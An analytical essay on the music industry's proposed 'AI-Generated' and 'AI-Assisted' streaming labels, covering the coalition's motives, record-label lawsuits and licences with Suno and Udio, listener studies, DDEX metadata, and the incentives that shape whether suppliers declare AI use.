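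IMPALA has the most detailed ideas about what should come next. Its *Digital Music Plan*, dated June, has a chapter on provenance labelling, which would tell people where music comes from, as wine labels do (IMPALA, 2026). The categories would include artists signed to a record company, self-released artists, library music and AI-generated music, with the AI tool named. The July labels cover only AI use and don't name the tool. IMPALA calls provenance labelling "a commercial imperative" and a chance to make independent music more visible. Self-released artists might not welcome being put in a different category from artists with record deals.

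IMPALA also wants AI-generated music to earn less. On 30 July IMPALA (2026) repeated its recommendation that "materially AI generated" music should stay out of recommendation algorithms and royalty pools, and that nobody should upload tracks made with unlicensed tools. It called the agreement on labels and definitions "foundational". If services followed these recommendations and used the coalition's definition, tracks with the black tile would earn nothing. The coalition as a whole didn't propose excluding tracks from royalties on 10 July.

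SAG-AFTRA calls transparency "only the beginning". Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, used the announcement to repeat the union's demand that nobody use AI to replace, imitate or exploit artists without consent and fair pay. The union's contract with record companies already covers consent and pay, but the labels don't. If a stranger had cloned Randy Travis's voice without permission and applied it to the same performance by James Dupré, the recording would get the same label.

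Harvey Mason jr. of the Recording Academy presents the labels as a way for artists to explain how they used AI. The Grammys take a similar approach. Under the rule the Academy adopted in 2023, only people can win, but a recording with AI material can compete if the human contribution is meaningful and relevant to the category. A song that a person wrote and a machine sang could therefore be eligible for a songwriting award but not for a performance award. The coalition's labels are cruder, since they classify the recording as a whole and don't cover the songwriting.

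Moiya McTier of the Human Artistry Campaign said the proposal delivers on transparency, one of the campaign's core principles. Supporters also say the labels protect the ingenuity of human artists, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A label can protect artists only if listeners, charts or streaming services treat labelled music differently. Both IFPI's chart principles and IMPALA's royalty proposal would treat it differently.

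### What record companies stand to gain

Record companies have an interest in limiting competition from AI tracks, although the coalition doesn't give this as a reason for the labels. Most streaming services put part of their revenue into a pool and share it roughly in proportion to plays, so every play of an AI track leaves slightly less for everyone else, which IMPALA calls dilution.

AI tracks take little money from other music for now. If they had 0.5% of plays, Apple's upper figure, they would take $500,000 from a pool of $100 million. They would take less on a service such as Deezer, which pays nothing for plays it identifies as fraudulent. Current losses don't seem large enough to explain the support for the labels. Record companies may be more worried about how fast AI music is growing, and independents also complain about the cost of dealing with fraud.

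The majors argue in court that the output of Suno and Udio competes with the recordings the two companies trained on, as Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* explains. Suno and Udio rely on fair use, an American defence that allows some copying without permission, and harm to the market for the original counts against that defence. Reliable labels would make it easier to measure how much listening AI tracks attract. It is only speculation that the majors want labels for this purpose, and at present the figures might not help them much.

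Record companies also make money from AI. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes licensing deals as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers, and as a bet that fans will find the technology less mysterious once they have played with it. That is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits what the companies have done since late 2025.

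### The licences and the lawsuits

The three major record companies sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 and have since each taken a different approach. The table shows each company's position in autumn 2026.

| Record company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing | Settled and licensed, October 2025 |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |

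According to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026), Suno's deal with Warner committed it to retiring its older models. Suno released the replacement, v6, on 9 September 2026, after developing it with Warner, BMG and Believe, all of which had signed licences. *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed data and records of which songs users preferred, and used nothing from Universal or Sony.

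Universal and Sony don't accept this, and on 18 September they sued Suno again over 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). They argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

The first suit covers 560 recordings and could cost Suno $84 million, according to the trade publication CMU (2026). At the same maximum of $150,000 a recording, the second suit could cost about $9 billion.

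Suno admits taking audio from YouTube to train its earlier models, but says this was fair use. On 30 October it asked the court to pause the second suit until the judge has ruled on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The deadline for motions that could decide the first case is 22 June 2027, so a ruling probably won't come before the second half of that year. Until then, neither side knows whether an AI company needs a licence, which affects what a licence is worth.

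Sony's dispute with Udio has followed a similar course. After a judge refused to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to its first case, the company filed a new one on 20 July over 30,117 of them. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings* lists the companies that have licensed music to Udio, including Universal, Warner, Believe, the music publisher Kobalt, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Sony argues that these deals, which it calls a "belated embrace of licensing", show that Udio should have had licences from the start.

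Even the companies still in court do not object to AI music in general. All three majors signed deals with the AI start-up Klay in November 2025 (ETCentric, *WMG Resolves Litigation with Udio in a Big Week for AI Music*, 2025). Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licence with the voice company ElevenLabs eight days before it sued Suno for the second time. ElevenLabs will build a platform where fans can remix and reinterpret tracks by artists who agree to take part, and the two companies will also develop AI tools for artists and songwriters.

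These deals have caused friction with musicians. The American Federation of Musicians, a union of instrumental players, has sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements (Tech Times, *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026). Billboard found that BMG, Believe and a Sony-owned label had put AI training rights into recent artist contracts, according to Wieduwilt's summary, *Labels are quietly adding AI training rights to record contracts* (2026). Artists who objected could win the right to approve individual uses, but not licences covering a company's whole catalogue. A record company and its artists can therefore agree that listeners should know about AI but disagree about who should profit from it.

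### Whether the two labels favour record companies

Record companies are suing AI companies, signing licences with them and using AI themselves, so it is reasonable to ask whether they designed the labels to suit themselves. They mostly sell recordings by human singers. If one of those singers adds AI backing vocals, the track gets the milder label and can still enter the Australian charts. Most of the music that would get the black tile comes from elsewhere, because the major record companies deliver too few new tracks to account for more than a small part of it.

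Money can also help a company get the milder label. A fan who types lyrics into Suno at home will get the black tile. Randy Travis's record is probably AI-Assisted because a person sang the vocal first, but few amateurs could match Warner's archive of his voice or the months of work that followed.

On the other hand, record companies proposed a second label for music in which their own artists use AI for things like backing vocals or strings. A single label for wholly generated music would have been much easier on them, because it would have left those uses unlabeled. They also set a strict limit on the second label, since one AI-generated lead vocal or key instrumental part is enough to put a star's record in the same category as spam.

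The labels also make no exception for licensed tools. If a fan used the ElevenLabs platform to make a new version of a Universal track with an AI lead vocal, and released it on a streaming service, it would need the same black tile as a track from an unlicensed generator. A company trying to promote its AI partners would presumably have wanted the labels to show listeners which tracks were made with licensed tools.

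The two labels favour recordings with people in the leading parts. This benefits record companies, which sell a lot of those recordings, and independent singers who work the same way. The idea that the majors chose the design for this reason is an inference, and the strict rule on lead vocals and key instruments is some evidence against it.

Glazier more or less accepts that the companies want both things. He told the Wall Street Journal that plenty of fans are happy to listen to AI music if they can tell when a real person is involved, and that artists should be free to use AI. "Transparency is just the best way to have it both ways," he said, as quoted by Music Business Worldwide.

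This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, because a company can consistently object to unlicensed training and hidden AI use while letting its own artists use AI openly. But it doesn't explain why there should be two classes of label. Spotify's part-by-part AI credits are also transparent, and they don't require anyone to decide whether a recording is "substantially" human. The case for two labels has to be that they are quick to understand, which is the advantage Oakley and Glazier claim for them.

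### Who did not sign

The eight backers do not include the American Federation of Musicians or any music publisher, songwriters' society, streaming service or AI company. The streaming services matter most in practice because they would have to show the labels, and their trade body has not committed them to doing so. The AI companies' absence is also a loss because Suno, for example, knows which files its own software produced, whereas a distributor usually has to ask. Suno has promised to use audio watermarks and fingerprints, which could eventually make it easier to check what suppliers declare.

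The labels may leave out lyrics and composition partly because publishers and songwriters' societies are not among their backers. IFPI and the RIAA represent the owners of recordings, and might reasonably hesitate to write rules for works that belong to others.

But this can't be the whole explanation. Songwriters belong to the Recording Academy, and the Human Artistry Campaign counts songwriters, composers and publishers among those it represents. The majors' parent companies also own large publishing businesses. Warner's settlement with Udio covered publishing as well as recordings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio (Correct)* (2025). Sony and Warner have also sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, alleging that it stole tens of thousands of songs, according to *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong,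 2026).

Publishers and songwriters' societies have also been active on AI. The National Music Publishers' Association, among others, has made a deal with Udio. Music Business Worldwide reports that GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026, and that its Danish and Canadian counterparts, Koda and SOCAN, have also sued Suno. These groups could have contributed much to a discussion about labelling AI-written songs.

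Cause and effect could also run the other way. If the record companies decided early to label only recordings, they would have had little reason to bring in the publishers. The announcement doesn't settle this, since it doesn't explain the exclusion or say whether the eight invited anyone else.

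## Do listeners want the labels, and what do labels do to listening

The organisations that did put their names to the labels argue mostly on behalf of listeners. Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Listeners want to know whether a recording uses generative AI.
2. They can't tell by listening.
3. A simple label would tell them.
4. Knowing would sustain their trust and the value they place on human work.

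The coalition implies that people can't hear whether music was made with AI, since they would hardly need a label if they could.

### Whether listeners want to know

The most widely quoted evidence comes from an online survey that Deezer commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. Between 6 and 10 October 2025, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. According to Wendel, 80% agreed that wholly AI-generated music should be clearly labelled. Among streaming users, 73% wanted to know if a service was recommending such music to them.

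There are reasons to discount the 80% a little. Deezer already labels these tracks and sells the software that finds them, so it has an interest in this result. Respondents also took a listening test at the start of the survey, and 71% said the results surprised them. People who have just mistaken AI music for human music are probably keener on labels than usual. Telling a pollster that you would like more information also takes no effort. Other answers show how loosely people predict their own behaviour. Of the streaming users, 66% said they would listen to fully AI-made music at least once out of curiosity and 40% said they would skip it without listening, so at least 6% must have said both.

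Other companies have found similar unease. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 44% of Americans said generative AI made them less interested in a piece of music, while 24% said it made them more interested. That 20-point gap was up from 13 points in May, according to Michigan Public. Bain's *In an AI Age, People Still Want the Radio Star* found that 62% of American consumers were less likely to engage with AI music or unwilling to. Neither figure measures demand for labels directly, but people who want to avoid AI music need some way to recognise it. The third or so of Luminate's respondents who didn't care either way have less use for a label.

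Spotify isn't part of the coalition, but its executive Gustav Söderström has also said that consumers would like to know what tools were used to make their music, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song*.

This evidence supports the black AI-Generated tile better than the white AI-Assisted one. Deezer asked about music that is 100% AI-generated. Luminate asked about music made with the help of AI, which would include our singer's track with synthetic strings, but its question was about interest, not labels. We can be fairly confident that most people want wholly AI-made music labelled, but much less confident that they also want to know about a few AI backing vocals.

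### Whether they can tell by ear

Deezer also reported that 97% of the 9,000 people surveyed couldn't tell AI music from human music. Ipsos played them three rock samples. Two were AI-generated and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

The figure is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks failed, according to a Verge article carried on The Verge Today. A listener who judges 80% of tracks correctly would still fail about half the time.

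The result is also worse than chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5%, but only 3% of respondents did. Something about these particular tracks misled people, and a different three might have produced a very different result.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful test at a Brazilian university. The researchers paired songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno. In June and July 2025, participants heard four pairs each and said which song in each pair was AI-made, or answered "both", "neither" or "can't say". The researchers kept the answers of 308 people who had passed an attention check and knew none of the songs.

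When the pairs were random, listeners who chose one song were right 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the two songs closely resembled each other, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. These rates exclude the 43% of answers in which people chose "both", "neither" or "can't say", all of which were wrong. With those included, about a third of answers were correct. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music.

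Streaming services don't play a similar human song for comparison, so the 53% figure is probably closer to everyday listening. The test may also overstate how well listeners can identify AI songs today, because its Suno songs dated from February 2025 or earlier and Suno has since replaced its models.

Musical training doesn't guarantee that listeners can tell AI music from human music either. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) tested 71 musically trained listeners on 18 short melodies, which were human-composed, AI-generated, or AI-generated and then revised by a composer. The listeners misjudged 54.7% of the human-composed melodies, only somewhat better than the two-thirds expected from guessing among three answers. The generator was a small program trained on one composer's melodies, so the study is weak evidence of how well listeners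 can identify music from Suno. *Melody or Machine* (2025), a paper about detection software, compared full songs and found that listeners rated the output of some generators as more realistic than human recordings.

So the coalition is right that most people can't reliably hear the difference, though "97%" exaggerates how well anyone has shown it.

### What happens when the label says "AI"

A label informs people only if they notice and understand it. Experiments leave little doubt that people respond to the word "AI". *Is there a "mind" behind the music* (Wu and Holmes, 2026), published in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, examines whether people imagine a story while they listen to instrumental music, and how engaging that story is. It reports two preregistered studies, with plans published in advance, of 399 American adults in total. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less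 deeply with music labeled as AI* connected the paper to the industry's argument over mandatory disclosure.

In the first study, 99 people heard six one-minute classical clips, all composed by humans, and guessed whether each was by a person or a computer. They were more likely to imagine a story when they believed the composer was human. The belief could have prompted the story, but a vivid story might also have made people think the composer was human.

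The second study dealt with this problem by assigning the labels. Another 300 people heard eight piano clips, four by composers such as Mozart and Ravel and four that AI software had modelled on them. While each clip played, the screen showed either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and half of these labels were false. People imagined a story for 57% of the clips with the human label and 50% of those with the AI label. Their engagement averaged 3.42 on a six-point scale with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label. The clip's true origin, human or AI, made no significant difference.

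The effect is real but small. The gap in engagement is about a sixth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied. Each participant also saw both labels, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing. Piano music without words is also very different from a pop record, where a singer's persona might make the label matter more, or the lyrics might make it matter less.

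*Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) found that listeners' ratings of songs with vocals didn't differ significantly by whether the songs were attributed to a human musician or an AI model. This held for all eight measures, including liking, beauty and feeling moved. The 400 participants, from the United States and Britain, heard three songs in Norwegian, which none of them understood. Before each song, they read a paragraph about its supposed creator, which was always a human musician for half of them and always an AI model for the other half.

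The two studies' results are closer than they look, however. In Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment, after a neutral description, songs credited to an AI model scored about 4 points lower for liking on a 100-point scale and almost 6 points lower for beauty. The AI label in the piano study lowered engagement by a similar share of its scale. Fleckenstein and colleagues designed their experiment to detect an effect nearly twice as large as the piano study's, so their null result can't rule out a small penalty. But it does make a large one unlikely, at least for people who hear unfamiliar songs in a language they don't know.

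Genre seems to matter too. *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports two tests with German-speaking listeners. In the first, with 425 people, disclosing AI didn't lower ratings of electronic dance music. The second covered both pop and dance music, with 1,248 regular listeners. Those who didn't know the origin slightly preferred the AI songs. In their ProMarket article, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), the researchers explain that telling people about the AI reduced their wish to hear a song again and the price they would pay for it, mainly among the pop listeners. Earlier work by Daniel Shank and colleagues found a similar split, with a penalty for classical music but none for electronic music. Perhaps people already think of electronic music as machine-made, so the label doesn't upset them.

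In one study in Singapore, listeners reported more happiness, interest and awe when researchers labelled AI-made pop songs as AI-made than when they labelled them as human-made (Hedrih, 2025, *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias*).

### Enjoying a song and playing it again

Marketing researchers Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe offer a way to reconcile some of these results. In principle, 88% of the consumers they studied preferred human-made music. But within 60 seconds of hearing a song, people rated it as highly with an AI label as with a human one, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026). Even those who enjoyed the AI music were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. Their paper, *Liking Without Endorsing*, includes relistening and sharing among the things people hold back from. Poe thinks listeners like the music but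 "don't want to be seen liking it". That explains a reluctance to share better than a reluctance to listen again, since people can relisten in private.

The German results fit this pattern, since disclosure made people less interested in hearing the song again. For a musician, that may matter more than a slightly lower rating, because streaming income depends on repeat plays.

But most of these studies measured what people said they would do, and behaviour can differ. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025), 654 Americans read part of a ChatGPT story labelled as either human or AI writing, then decided how much of their own money or effort to give up to read the rest. Abel and Johnson report in Stuff (2025) that most participants said they preferred human writing, yet they put as much time and money into the story under either label. The result may not carry over from fiction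 to music, since Edelblum and Poe found that people's dislike of AI authorship persisted after the first encounter with poetry but not with songs. Still, it is a reason not to predict lost plays from stated reluctance alone.

The coalition's last premise concerns trust and the value of human work. Friedrichsen and her co-authors argue that transparency may protect human musicians, because listeners who can find music they know to be human-made will keep spending on it. That is plausible, but the immediate gain would be small because AI tracks get so little of the listening. These experiments measured enjoyment, engagement and willingness to pay, not whether people trust a service more once it labels AI music, so the coalition has little evidence for its claim about trust, though the claim may well be true.

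The experiments also used plainer labels than the coalition's. "Composer: AI" in the middle of a screen is hard to miss or misunderstand. A small tile beside a song title is easier to overlook, and listeners have to know that "AI" and "ai" mean different things. Wu and Holmes didn't study music that people and AI make together, so their result doesn't show how the white tile would affect listeners.

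### Whether the penalty is fair

People imagined fewer stories during a Mozart sonata when the label credited it to AI, even though the notes were the same. In *AI performer bias* (Ansani et al., 2024), listeners heard identical piano performances and preferred the one they thought a human had played. When asked what differed, they described differences in rhythm, tempo and dynamics that did not exist.

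Artists can object that if the word "AI" alone lowers people's opinion of a track, a label can penalise it whatever it sounds like. A singer might lose listeners over an AI-generated string part that nobody would have noticed, so she may decide not to mention it on the distributor's form.

The usual reply is that listeners are entitled to care about more than sound. Someone who learns that a singer mimed at a concert can feel cheated without having heard anything wrong. *Moral echoes* provides good evidence that people do care about more than sound. When participants read that the creator had behaved immorally, for example by abusing young artists who came for guidance, they liked the same recording about 8 points less out of 100, roughly twice the difference for AI. Few people would want to hide the abuse to protect the song's ratings.

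Some listeners also object to AI music for reasons that don't depend on how a track sounds. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, invited 178 participants to comment on it in their own words. Some objected that it replaces musicians or relies on their work without consent, and others missed the artist's personality and the history behind a song. Some participants didn't mind where a song came from as long as it was good.

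I​n my singer's case the reply is weaker than in the case of a track made from one typed sentence.

She sang and played the song herself, so a listener who takes "ai" to mean that a machine made everything has misunderstood the label. Imagined flaws aren't a good reason to mark a track down either, and the piano experiment suggests that they account for part of the penalty. A fair label would let people act on what they care about without misleading them about the rest, which is hard to do with two letters.

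Listeners' general attitude to AI also predicted how much they liked the music in an experiment by Stammer and colleagues, in which every track was AI-made. The researchers told one group that the music was AI-generated and another that it came from film soundtracks. The soundtrack group liked it more, by 3.18 to 2.88 on a five-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for attitudes to AI and other traits. The choice of generator mattered more, since tracks from Suno scored about 0.6 points higher than tracks from Stable Audio.

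### What people make of a track with no label

Many of these experiments compare music credited to AI with music credited to a human. The coalition offers no label for human-made music, so listeners would instead be comparing labeled music with unlabeled music, and their reactions would depend partly on what they think a missing label means.

Stammer and colleagues told a third group that some of the music was human-composed and some AI-generated, and asked them to judge each track for themselves. Once these participants suspected that AI might be involved, they gave the unlabeled tracks an average rating of 2.87, almost exactly the same as the rating from people who knew the music was AI-made. The first study by Wu and Holmes also suggests that listeners who suspect AI don't assume a track is human-made. Its participants knew that a computer might have composed any of the clips. Every composer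 was human, but the participants' average guess was only about 5 on a scale from −100 (certainly a computer) to 100 (certainly a human).

People's ratings also correlate with their guesses about who made the music. Chang and Jing found this even among melodies that were all AI-generated. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI-made piece believed a human had composed it. A music researcher who ran a similar guessing game with a San Diego bar audience came to think that the guess matters more than whether it is right, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Can you tell AI music from human music* (2026).

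Experimenters who ask "human or AI?" put the doubt in people's minds, though. Everyday listeners seem more trusting. In the Deezer survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended them wholly AI-made music, and another 25% weren't sure. Some of the 58% were surely right, since Deezer, for one, keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Still, most people seem to assume a track is human-made until something makes them wonder.

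Seeing the labels regularly might remind people that AI music is common and make them as wary of unlabelled tracks as Stammer's third group was. Or people might come to rely on the labels and assume that a track without one involved no AI. The second seems more likely to me, judging by how people read other warning marks, such as the one for explicit lyrics, but none of these experiments tested it by mixing labelled and unlabelled tracks in a real music app.

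## Why suppliers would or would not declare AI use

Listeners can infer something from a missing label only if music suppliers declare their AI use. The coalition's scheme relies on the artist, record company or distributor to report what went into a recording. A supplier can hide AI use by leaving a field blank, and even an honest supplier has to know what was used and get that information through several companies intact.

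### From the studio to the service

The singer with the AI strings knows what she added herself, but she may not know that the drum loop she bought online was AI-generated, or that her mixing engineer replaced a weak harmony with a synthetic one. If she has a manager, the person who fills in the distributor's form may not have been in the studio.

Most artists still rely on memory and a form to declare AI use. Sound Credit, which sells software for tracking studio credits, tries to solve this by letting people enter an AI tool during the session as a contributor with a role, just as they would credit a guitarist. Venable's *The Infrastructure Challenge* (2026) favours having the recording software write down the "recipe" while the music is being made.

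The forms' categories differ from the coalition's and from each other's. Offstep's *Understanding AI Usage Levels in Music Creation* describes a distributor's form with four levels. The second, "Human Created, AI-Assisted", covers AI mastering and a chatbot that suggests rhymes, neither of which would qualify a recording for the coalition's AI-Assisted label. A human vocal over an AI-made backing track belongs at the third level, "Partially AI-Generated", but the coalition would probably label it AI-Generated. An artist who assumed the terms meant the same thing in both systems would mislabel both tracks.

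The distributor then converts the answers into a DDEX message. DDEX's format for announcing new releases is Electronic Release Notification (ERN). Suppliers have been able to mark music as entirely, partially or not at all AI-made since early 2025, according to The Local's *Sweden's Spotify introduces transparency measures to tackle AI abuse* (2025). Isherwood (2025), writing for DDEX's secretariat that April, described the same three options. The more detailed standard that Spotify backed in September 2025 lets suppliers say whether AI contributed to the vocals, instrumentation or post-production. Spotify named 19 partners in the work, including DistroKid, CD Baby and Believe.

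LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a distributor's technical guide, shows how AI use is declared in ERN version 4.3.2. Each track has a ContainsAI field with the value None, Partly or All, and each contributor can have a similar value. If AI did an entire job, the message lists a contributor called GenerativeAI in place of a person's name, with a role such as vocalist.

Version 4.3 has none of these fields, so a distributor that still uses it cannot record the singer's answer. The service also has to accept the newer version. YouTube's guide for music partners lists 4.3 and several older versions, but not 4.3.2. The guide may be out of date, since YouTube announced in October 2026 that it would label AI music, according to The A.V. Club's *YouTube to start sticking labels on AI-generated music*. Spotify began testing AI credits on 16 April 2026, with DistroKid as the first distributor, according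 to We Rave You's *Spotify is now showing AI credits in song info* (2026). An artist with a different distributor could have answered every question truthfully that week and still had no AI credit on Spotify.

Losing a declaration matters more if services take a missing one to mean that no AI was used. Apple introduced its own optional AI tags in March 2026 and told suppliers in the specification that it would assume no AI was used if a tag was missing, according to PYMNTS. Under that rule, Apple would treat a track made with AI as a human recording whether the supplier lied, the supplier forgot to declare the AI use, or the declaration was lost.

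### From DDEX's categories to two labels

A guide from the music-promotion company Dynamoi sorts AI use into five categories that suppliers can declare. The table applies the coalition's definitions to each.

| Declared AI use | Coalition's label | What the category leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vocals | AI-Generated for a lead vocal, AI-Assisted for backing vocals | Whether the vocal is lead or backing |
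| Instrumentation | AI-Generated for a key part, otherwise AI-Assisted | Whether the part is key |
| Post-production | Usually none | Whether the tool generated any sound |
| Composition | None | Nothing, since the labels cover only the recording |
| Lyrics | None | Nothing, for the same reason |

A complete song from Suno is easy to label because the supplier declares AI vocals, instrumentation and composition, and the first two are enough for the black tile. In most other cases, the label also depends on how important the AI part is. A precise credit could settle this for a voice, if it were "lead vocalist" rather than just "vocalist", but no job title shows whether a saxophone part is the one everybody remembers.

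The ContainsAI field is even less useful for choosing a label, because "Partly" could mean a band with an AI singer, which is AI-Generated, or a folk song with AI strings, which is AI-Assisted. On LabelGrid's form, suppliers distinguish "minor AI assistance only" from AI that generated "material portions", but the form then converts both answers to "Partly".

"All" is also unreliable. Suppose a band plays a song that a chatbot wrote. LabelGrid asks about the recording and the composition separately and gives the track the higher of the two values, so it would label this track "All", the same as a song from Suno. Sound Credit's software works from the list of contributors and would produce "Partly" because the players are human. The coalition wants no label on the track. According to Sound Credit, DDEX lets a recording marked "All" list only AI contributors. If so, LabelGrid's method would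 also break the standard whenever it listed the band.

DDEX describes the whole-track signal as working "at, for now, a very simple level" and says discussions about expanding it continue. The obvious fix is a new field where the supplier picks the coalition's label directly. Someone would still have to decide whether a part such as the strings is key, but software would no longer have to infer the label.

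### What declaring costs an artist

Even with a perfect form, suppliers have to want to fill it in truthfully. Leaving conscience aside, a supplier gains by declaring only if

income lost to the label < chance of being caught × loss if caught.

The loss if caught includes everything that follows from exposure, such as bad press, withheld royalties or removal from a service.

In an example with invented figures, an established artist uses AI for the backing vocals on a new single that would earn $50,000 in its first year without a label. The AI-Assisted label would put off enough listeners to cost her 4% of that, or $2,000. If she doesn't declare the AI, there is a 10% chance that a collaborator or a journalist exposes her, and the embarrassment would cost her $60,000 across her whole catalogue. Hiding the AI would therefore cost her $6,000 on average, so she should declare it. Staying quiet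 would be better only if the chance of exposure were below about 3%.

If AI sang the lead, the label would be AI-Generated, which might cost her $15,000 through lost listeners and exclusion from the charts. Hiding it would still cost $6,000 on average at the same 10% risk of exposure, so she is better off hiding it unless that risk rises above 25%. The risk may well be higher for a lead vocal, because more people hear it and wonder about it. But if it stays below 25%, the same artist could sensibly declare the small use of AI and conceal the large one.

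It is uncertain how much an AI label reduces listening, and experiments have mostly found small effects. Suppliers may fear a larger drop. TechRadar's *Apple Music is flagging AI slop before Spotify has even started* predicts that most listeners would assume a tagged song was made entirely by AI and skip it, even if AI contributed only a tiny portion, and its author would do the same. Spotify has tried to make disclosure less risky by promising not to down-rank tracks because their makers disclosed AI, but it can't promise how listeners will react.

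For many musicians, the streaming income at stake is trivial. In a foreword to *Version 0.5 AI Music Streaming Draft* (2025), the singer-songwriter Tift Merritt puts her monthly Spotify income at about $30, for 100,000 streams. If an AI label reduced the streams of someone in her position by 5%, she would lose $1.50 a month. Such musicians would probably decide based on pride, what other musicians think, and how annoying the form is.

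Anonymous creators have less to fear from exposure, because the public doesn't know their names and they could start again under a new persona. Breaking Rust, an AI country project, had more than two million monthly listeners on Spotify, which listed it as a verified artist. PYMNTS reports that its Instagram page never mentioned AI and that its creator has never come forward.

### How fraud with AI tracks makes money

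People who upload tracks in bulk for bots to play have the most reason to hide their use of AI. Deezer reports that up to 85% of streams on fully AI-made tracks are fraudulent, but a few operators with many bots could account for most of those streams, so the share of AI music uploaders who commit fraud could be lower.

Because services divide their royalty pool by plays, a fake play that goes unnoticed earns as much as a real one. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a subscription costs $12 a month and each play earns $0.003. An account that plays two-minute tracks around the clock makes 21,600 plays in a 30-day month, worth about $65. A hundred such accounts bring in $6,480 a month and cost $1,200, leaving a profit of $5,280 before the distributor's fee. The $6,480 comes out of other musicians' share of the pool.

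A hundred accounts playing one song all day would be easy to spot, so the operator needs many tracks. If the same plays are spread over 1,000 tracks, each gets 2,160 a month and looks like the work of a modestly successful unknown artist. Recording 1,000 songs used to be expensive, and copying other people's songs risked a match with the originals. A generator makes new ones for almost nothing. The potential rewards have also grown, as Spotify's yearly payouts rose from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024. Spotify said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months, though it didn't say how many were AI-made.

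This operator worries about attention from the service. A thousand new tracks from one account, all declared as wholly AI-made, would probably prompt an investigation. He isn't worried about losing listeners, because bots don't skip labelled songs. Suppose declaring the tracks would cost him $60,000 of the roughly $63,000 he makes in a year. If he hides the AI and the service catches him, he loses $15,000, which covers about two months' unpaid royalties and the cost of setting up new accounts. With a 50% chance of being caught during the year, hiding costs him $7,500 on average, far less than declaring.

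Better detection alone might not persuade the supplier to declare AI use. If he can return under another name each time he is caught, the service would have to catch him four times a year before declaring cost him less than not declaring. Increasing what he loses each time would help more. Distributors could, for instance, hold back royalties for longer or check who their customers are.

In July 2026, Deezer began removing fully AI-made tracks that people had promoted with fake plays or that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. These measures punish fraud and clear out unused files, and a false or missing declaration does not trigger them.

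Some of the coalition's members also want to use the labels in ways that would make suppliers less likely to declare AI use. Under IMPALA's proposal to keep AI-generated music out of royalty pools, a supplier who declared a track as AI-generated would lose all of its streaming income. Fraudsters were never likely to declare, but the rule would also apply to Telisha Jones, who talks openly about making Xania Monet's songs with Suno.

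### Nobody has published a declaration rate

IFPI didn't say in the July announcement who would check declarations, what would happen to a supplier who lied, or where an artist could appeal if a service put the black tile on her own singing. The coalition doesn't seem to have published rules on any of this since, though the promised work on implementation could eventually cover all three.

Distributors' forms are not much stricter. Offstep tells artists that there is currently no penalty for selecting any level of AI use, and that it may compare their answers with automated analysis of the audio. It doesn't say what happens if the two differ.

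No service appears to have published how many AI-made tracks carry a declaration. Interspace Music's *Spotify AI Credits Went Live. Disclosure Only Travels Through Your Distributor* says the AI field is blank for most of the catalogue, which is plausible because the field is so new, but it gives no count. A blank is also not a failure to declare if the track was made without AI, as a 1970s soul record would have been. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (Bhargava, Chen and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that, without a duty to disclose, nobody knows how many artists on Spotify are AI-made.

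The known cases are discouraging. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) describes a leaked report that found no AI label for well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Tidal or Deezer. A few famous examples don't show how often suppliers fail to declare AI use, and Deezer detects AI tracks by analysing the audio, so suppliers aren't solely to blame for its missing labels. Still, obscure AI acts are unlikely to be labelled more reliably than these artists, who were already known to be AI.

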